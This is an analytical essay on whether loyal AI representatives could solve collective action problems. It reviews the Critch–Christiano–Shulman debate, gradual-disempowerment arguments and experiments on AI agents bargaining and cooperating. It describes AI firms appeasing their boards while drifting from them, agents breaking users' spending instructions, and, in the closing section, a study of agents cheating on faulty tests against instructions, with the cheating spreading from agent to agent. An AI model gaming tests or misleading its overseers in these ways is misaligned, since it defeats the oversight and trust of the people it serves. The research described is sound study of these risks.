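Suppose each of the ten groups promises 5 units for flood defences on condition that all ten sign. If one refuses, the contract lapses, total spending falls back to 9.1 units, and everyone is worse off. A group can no longer refuse and still enjoy the defences the others pay for, so each has good reason to sign.

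The condition has to be believable. If nine groups sign and the tenth refuses, the nine could still pay 5 units each and have defences of 45, which is much better for them than 9.1. The tenth would then have nearly as much protection as if it had signed, and twice as much to spend on itself. A group that expects the others to pay anyway will refuse, so the signatories need a way to bind themselves, such as giving the money to a trustee who must return it unless all ten have paid.

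Groups can choose the condition themselves. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) studies players who set a minimum number of members before deciding whether to join. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014), participants voted on what everyone should give, and the result was binding only if the vote was unanimous. Participants who voted contributed significantly more in total than those who decided separately.

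Treaties already use conditions like this. The Paris Agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined, which happened in less than a year. But joining required no particular cut in emissions, so the condition secured wide membership without securing large cuts. A stricter treaty could require each country to make large cuts only if others did too. It would still need a way to deal with countries that broke their word, such as a deposit they would lose.

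## Whether personal AI representatives would close the gap

Most groups would find it tedious to draft a treaty with deposits, trustees and conditions, and to check every year that the other side complies. An *AI representative*, meaning an AI system aligned to one person or group that advises, invests and negotiates for them, might do this work cheaply. If each of the ten groups had one, they might reach many agreements that people would miss. Researchers have argued since at least 2021 about whether that would be enough to close the gap.

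### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, started the argument with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. In the first, companies buy software that can do a manager's job, and companies that don't buy it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. Within a few years they replace nearly all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

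The firms make deals too quickly for banks to handle, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that the firms have done harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely appease them. In the end, the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

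In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. All the versions end the same way, and Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead along the way, and anyone who wanders off catches up, but the group still arrives. He concludes that fixing one company or one AI system may achieve little if competition remains as strong.

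In the discussion below the post, Critch described what he thought was happening inside each company. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check what it wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop.

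Suppose ten firms earn 10 units a year each, and regular meetings save each firm from 2 units' worth of bad decisions. A firm that drops the meetings moves faster and takes half a unit of business from each of its nine rivals. It gains 4.5 units and loses 2, so it comes out 2.5 units ahead whatever the others do. If all ten firms drop the meetings, the business they take from each other cancels out, and each earns 8 units instead of 10. A perfectly loyal adviser to any one firm would still recommend dropping the meetings, unless it could get the other nine to keep theirs in return.

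### Misaligned firms or a failed bargain

Paul Christiano thought the story described AI systems that were misaligned in the ordinary sense. He accepted that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but he argued that an aligned firm would also automate and trade at full speed, and would give its profits to its shareholders or spend them as they wished. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure those as it had to secure electricity. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when an AI keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

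The example of the ten firms supports part of his objection. Their owners lose 2 units each to competition but still receive the other 8. For the world to end up without oxygen, the AI systems would also have to stop serving their owners once the meetings end, and a failed bargain over meetings doesn't explain why they would.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A system that loses 0.01 per cent of its alignment at each step seems nearly perfect, but after a million steps it has practically none left. Each board accepts a small loss to keep up, and the losses accumulate. He called this a bargaining failure, since all the boards would have preferred a deal to stop it.

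He also worried that the most growth-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves did. Christiano asked for an example. If American and Chinese manufacturers both make widgets, an American firm that gives its know-how to Chinese competitors will lose money, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that automated firms might agree to charge each other less when both gained. But that is ordinary trade, and it gives them no obvious advantage over the governments that regulate them.

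Christiano thought that keeping human values would be a very small disadvantage in such a competition, and cited Shulman's argument about interstellar travel. He also estimated that if people on average save 99 per cent of their income and one person saves only 95 per cent, her share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third.) Critch accepted that the disadvantage is tiny in the long run, but he expected the early years to be much more dangerous.

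Carl Shulman objected that a handful of governments could force a slowdown once they knew a catastrophe was coming. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about it would warn leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers are few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else.

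Another participant imagined leaders handing military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but worse at the job than anyone realises. In this scenario, the systems sincerely recommend automatic threats, the threats trigger one another, and the war moves too fast for people to stop. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to be trusted with such decisions should be able to forecast the danger. The other participant was less sure that leaders could tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

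The two sides agreed on several points. Christiano said that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said that his argument would weaken if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers. Critch agreed that better alignment would help, and wanted new researchers to work on cooperation mainly because he thought fewer people were working on it than on alignment. He put the chance that rival cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

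Shulman's argument is most convincing for the danger he had in mind, in which leaders learn that a policy will kill them and so have an excellent reason to stop it. They have less reason to act when the harm is smaller or uncertain, or falls mainly on other people. In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies sounded rather like Critch's boards when they asked for a slower pace, and the American president refused. A few governments would also decide whether to force a slowdown, so of the ten groups, only those that controlled such a government could bring one about.

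### A representative for every person

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed giving everyone the kind of adviser that Shulman expected governments to have. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, an essay he says took about an hour and a half, he argues that the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had a capable, aligned AI representative early enough. People could then invest as well as anyone else. Their representatives would also notice if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy, and would point out when a user was making a mistake by the user's own standards.

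To make this possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user, while the original company still earned money from the model. Some central restrictions would remain, such as those against making biological weapons. He isn't sure that good representatives would arrive before people had lost much of their power.

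One reader thought this timing problem was fatal. While AI is still fairly weak, a busy worker with an AI adviser will lose to the full-time lawyers and officials of a large organisation, who have AI advisers too. By the time AI is good enough that the user's own skill no longer matters, the worker will have lost her job and her influence. The same reader asked who would pay for everyone's computing, and what would stop a government from insisting that each representative obey the law first and its user second. Even a flawless representative might gain little for its user, because someone with no savings and no useful labour has nothing to offer in a bargain.

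Another reader replied that the powerful are not a single group. Politicians and companies need allies to change a law, and some would want to protect the system of representatives while others tried to corrupt it. This makes a complete takeover less likely, but it gives the worker nothing to bargain with.

Most of these difficulties don't arise for the ten groups, because each is assumed to have a loyal AI and 10 units to bargain with. The groups are therefore a good test of what representatives could do at their best.

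### Whether cleverer parties cooperate better

David Duvenaud and his co-authors believe that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve important collective action problems. Duvenaud isn't certain. He thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together.

Duvenaud gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to be the first to make a binding threat. Suppose two states are dividing 10 units, and each diplomat irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 7. Either commitment would have worked if the other side had still been free to give way, but together they rule out any deal. Duvenaud adds that a state with a weaker diplomat might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement because it suspects, perhaps correctly,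 that the agreement is a trap.

Intelligence should help with some of the obstacles to a bargain. A clever representative can find a trade that nobody had thought of, write a contract that covers more possibilities and notice cheating sooner. It can't remove obstacles that arise even between perfectly rational parties, such as the private information in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. To overcome that obstacle, representatives would need a way to prove what they know, perhaps by letting a trusted program inspect them both. One participant in the 2021 discussion argued that aligned AI systems could work out such methods themselves, since each would gain by becoming a system that others could trust.

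Duvenaud's other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But other people in the city care only about their own growth, and earn more because they don't have to look after monkeys. Governments and companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

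The monkeys' story is mainly about losing a share. They would be much safer if they always held a tenth of the city's wealth, as each of the ten groups does. The arms race is the harder example for someone who defends preserving shares, because both sides can stay equally rich throughout and still fail to stop it.

### States and companies with AI of their own

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit asks the reader to imagine that people have 60 per cent of the world's agency, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent, stressing that the numbers are only illustrative. He points out that if everyone gets a loyal AI, companies and states will presumably get them too, and theirs may be much more powerful because they can spend more on computing.

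On his numbers, the shares stay the same if AI makes people, companies and states equally more effective. If AI doubles what people can do but triples what companies and states can do, people's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If people's effectiveness still doubles but that of companies and states grows tenfold, people's share falls to 23 per cent.

Large companies already have better lawyers than most people. Kulveit thinks AI would widen this gap, because today both sides are limited to human brains. Someone who sues a large company can sometimes outsmart even the best lawyer it can find, but a cheap AI model would have much less chance against an expensive one running on far more computing power. Companies also lose a great deal of information and time when people pass work to each other, and AI could remove most of that loss. Even if a company could use only the same model as everyone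 else, its many copies would share one goal, unlike the representatives of a million different people.

A reader asked why companies would do anything catastrophic to their own shareholders, who are people with their own representatives. In a related discussion, Kulveit or one of his co-authors on the 2025 paper answered that chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally lead. He also imagined an honest AI telling its user that the government needed drastic reform, but declining to help because its overseers wouldn't allow it. The reader's question is still a good one, because if shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, the company's agency partly belongs to them, and Kulveit's three percentages overlap.

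Each of the ten groups can afford the same AI, so unequal computing power need not be a problem for them. But if a better negotiator wins a larger share of each deal, every group has a reason to keep buying more computing power for its AI. The groups could then spend much of what they gain from bargaining on the bargaining itself, as they did on ships for the mineral deposit.

Kulveit expects representatives to help somewhat, and the 2025 paper recommends developing them, but he thinks people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. One commenter suggested combining the two in a giant parliament, where the government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI and the AIs would debate under fixed rules. This could solve the problem of unequal computing power, but people would depend heavily on whoever ran the parliament. They would be similarly dependent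 on the state under the tax and index-fund plans, which need it to keep paying.

### AI agents that buy and sell for people

Kulveit wrote that his research group had tried to study bargaining between stronger and weaker AI systems but had to cut the work back for lack of money. Others have since run such experiments.

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then Claude agents traded for them without consulting them again. In the run where people exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

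The company also ran versions of the market in which some people had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

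The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Greenblatt hopes that people would choose the most loyal and capable representative, but these results suggest they may not be able to tell which one it is.

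*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between nine older models that bargained over real cars, electronics and houses. As sellers, most of the models made nearly ten times as much profit as the weakest. Some agents broke their users' instructions by buying things the user couldn't afford or selling below cost. Others kept haggling without reaching a deal.

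These experiments also bear on transaction costs, which Coase thought prevented many worthwhile deals. The 69 employees form 2,346 pairs, and few of them would have spent a week asking each other about items like old bicycles. Anthropic suggests that agents could increase the gains from trade by reducing this kind of friction, and 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for the service. But the experiment didn't measure how many deals people would have made without AI. All the deals were also private ones between two people, so they don't show that agents could help a thousand towns agree on a sea wall, where each town can gain by staying out of the talks.

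In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told AI agents what the other side wanted in a negotiation over several issues. The agents understood this information early on, but it didn't reliably get them better terms, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. When the agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their moves looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. The trades in which one group gives way on the pace of change and another on the law depend on using information about what the other side wants.

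In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents largely ignored their bargaining position, and they gave up more when they had a good alternative to the deal than when they had a bad one. People who used them would therefore have gained little from a better alternative. This weakness could even have protected the slow group when the fast group learned to make its own machine parts, but it is probably temporary. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply contracts where one side had private information, more capable models realised more of the possible gain and were better at avoiding loss-making contracts.

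### AI agents that share costs

Paying for flood defences is harder than selling a bicycle, because each party does better by leaving the cost to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied AI agents in games with this incentive. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional language models kept contributing 69 to 94 per cent, while models trained to reason at length before answering contributed only 27 to 63 per cent. The reasoning models explicitly worked out that they would do better by free-riding. *Draining the Energy Commons* mentions an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

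The cleverer agents cooperated less, but that doesn't settle Duvenaud's question. In a game where free-riding always earns more, a representative whose user asks it to earn as much as possible is right to free-ride, as each village does on the lake. The more useful test is whether clever agents can change the game so that free-riding no longer earns more.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each agent to maximise its own points in four games where cooperation benefits the group but each player can gain by defecting. Without any further arrangement, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

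The agents then played the same games with various arrangements to support cooperation. The table shows what the players got, on a scale from 0 per cent (everybody defects) to 100 per cent (everybody cooperates).

| Arrangement | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation, with a longer history | Partners change, and agents also see how a partner's earlier partners behaved | 23% |
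| Reputation | Partners change, and agents see what a partner did before | 32% |
| Repetition | The same agents play again and again | 59% |
| Mediator | Agents can let a third party choose for them, under rules they know in advance | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. Without an arrangement, this switching drove the average down to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to 99 per cent or more, because the better-performing models were good at cooperating once it benefited them.

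This is the most encouraging evidence for representatives, and it suggests an answer to Duvenaud. Greater ability seems to make cooperation harder unless the agents can make binding promises, in which case it makes cooperation easier. However, software carried out every contract in the experiment, so nobody had to trust a court, whereas two states in an arms race have no such software to enforce their agreements. The games also had only two or three players.

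The gains from contracts were also uneven. The version of Gemini that did not reason before answering averaged 114 per cent, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 45 per cent. A group with a poor representative could therefore gain from a contract and still fall behind other groups.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at much larger groups. They asked three models to write strategies for a user who wanted to benefit either the group or themselves. They then simulated 512 users, who played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and the attitude of anyone who was doing better. The table gives the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible outcome for the group) to 100 per cent (the best).

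| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, about 80 to 90 per cent of users ended up with selfish strategies. Each user had followed the strategy-stealing assumption by copying what worked, and almost everyone was worse off. But the agents were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, so the result applies to representatives that act for their users without negotiating. The study didn't test whether 64 of them could have agreed on a contract.

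Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to lose by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of the same model worked together for 20 rounds, and agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50 per cent of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17 per cent. Across eight models, general ability did not predict performance. Incentives can't explain these failures, so better training might fix them.

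Institutions that work for people may work differently for AI agents. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people gave much more to a common fund once they could punish free riders. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the chance to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. A society that handed its bargaining to such agents couldn't assume that its old methods of enforcement would still work.

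Good results need checking too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that an agent whose instructions mention a group target and a number of rounds may simply divide one by the other and contribute its equal share. This will look cooperative, but the agent might contribute the same amount when the danger was trivial or when nobody else was contributing. A useful representative would have to recognize those situations.

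Most of these experiments used small or older models, and AI has improved quickly since. The agents were following their instructions when they free-rode, which shows that loyalty to a user doesn't produce cooperation by itself. But the results don't establish what much more capable representatives would do, especially if people asked them to look for agreements instead of points.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

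All these arguments about representatives assume that an AI that is loyal when working alone stays loyal among other AI systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

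In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents who could see a record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated if the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent if it contained only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one in the record cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat being accepted.

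The study shows that testing an agent alone can give a misleading idea of how it will behave around other agents. A group that had carefully checked its representative might still find that it bent the rules after seeing other representatives get away with it. But the agents in the study were teammates on a programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study doesn't show that representatives of rival groups would learn to break treaties from each other.

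Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, the number fell to 12, and after two warnings, to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat: 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite being warned. A warning is a shared good, since it helps every agent that reads it, but it takes almost no effort to post, so loyal representatives might well provide warnings without a treaty.
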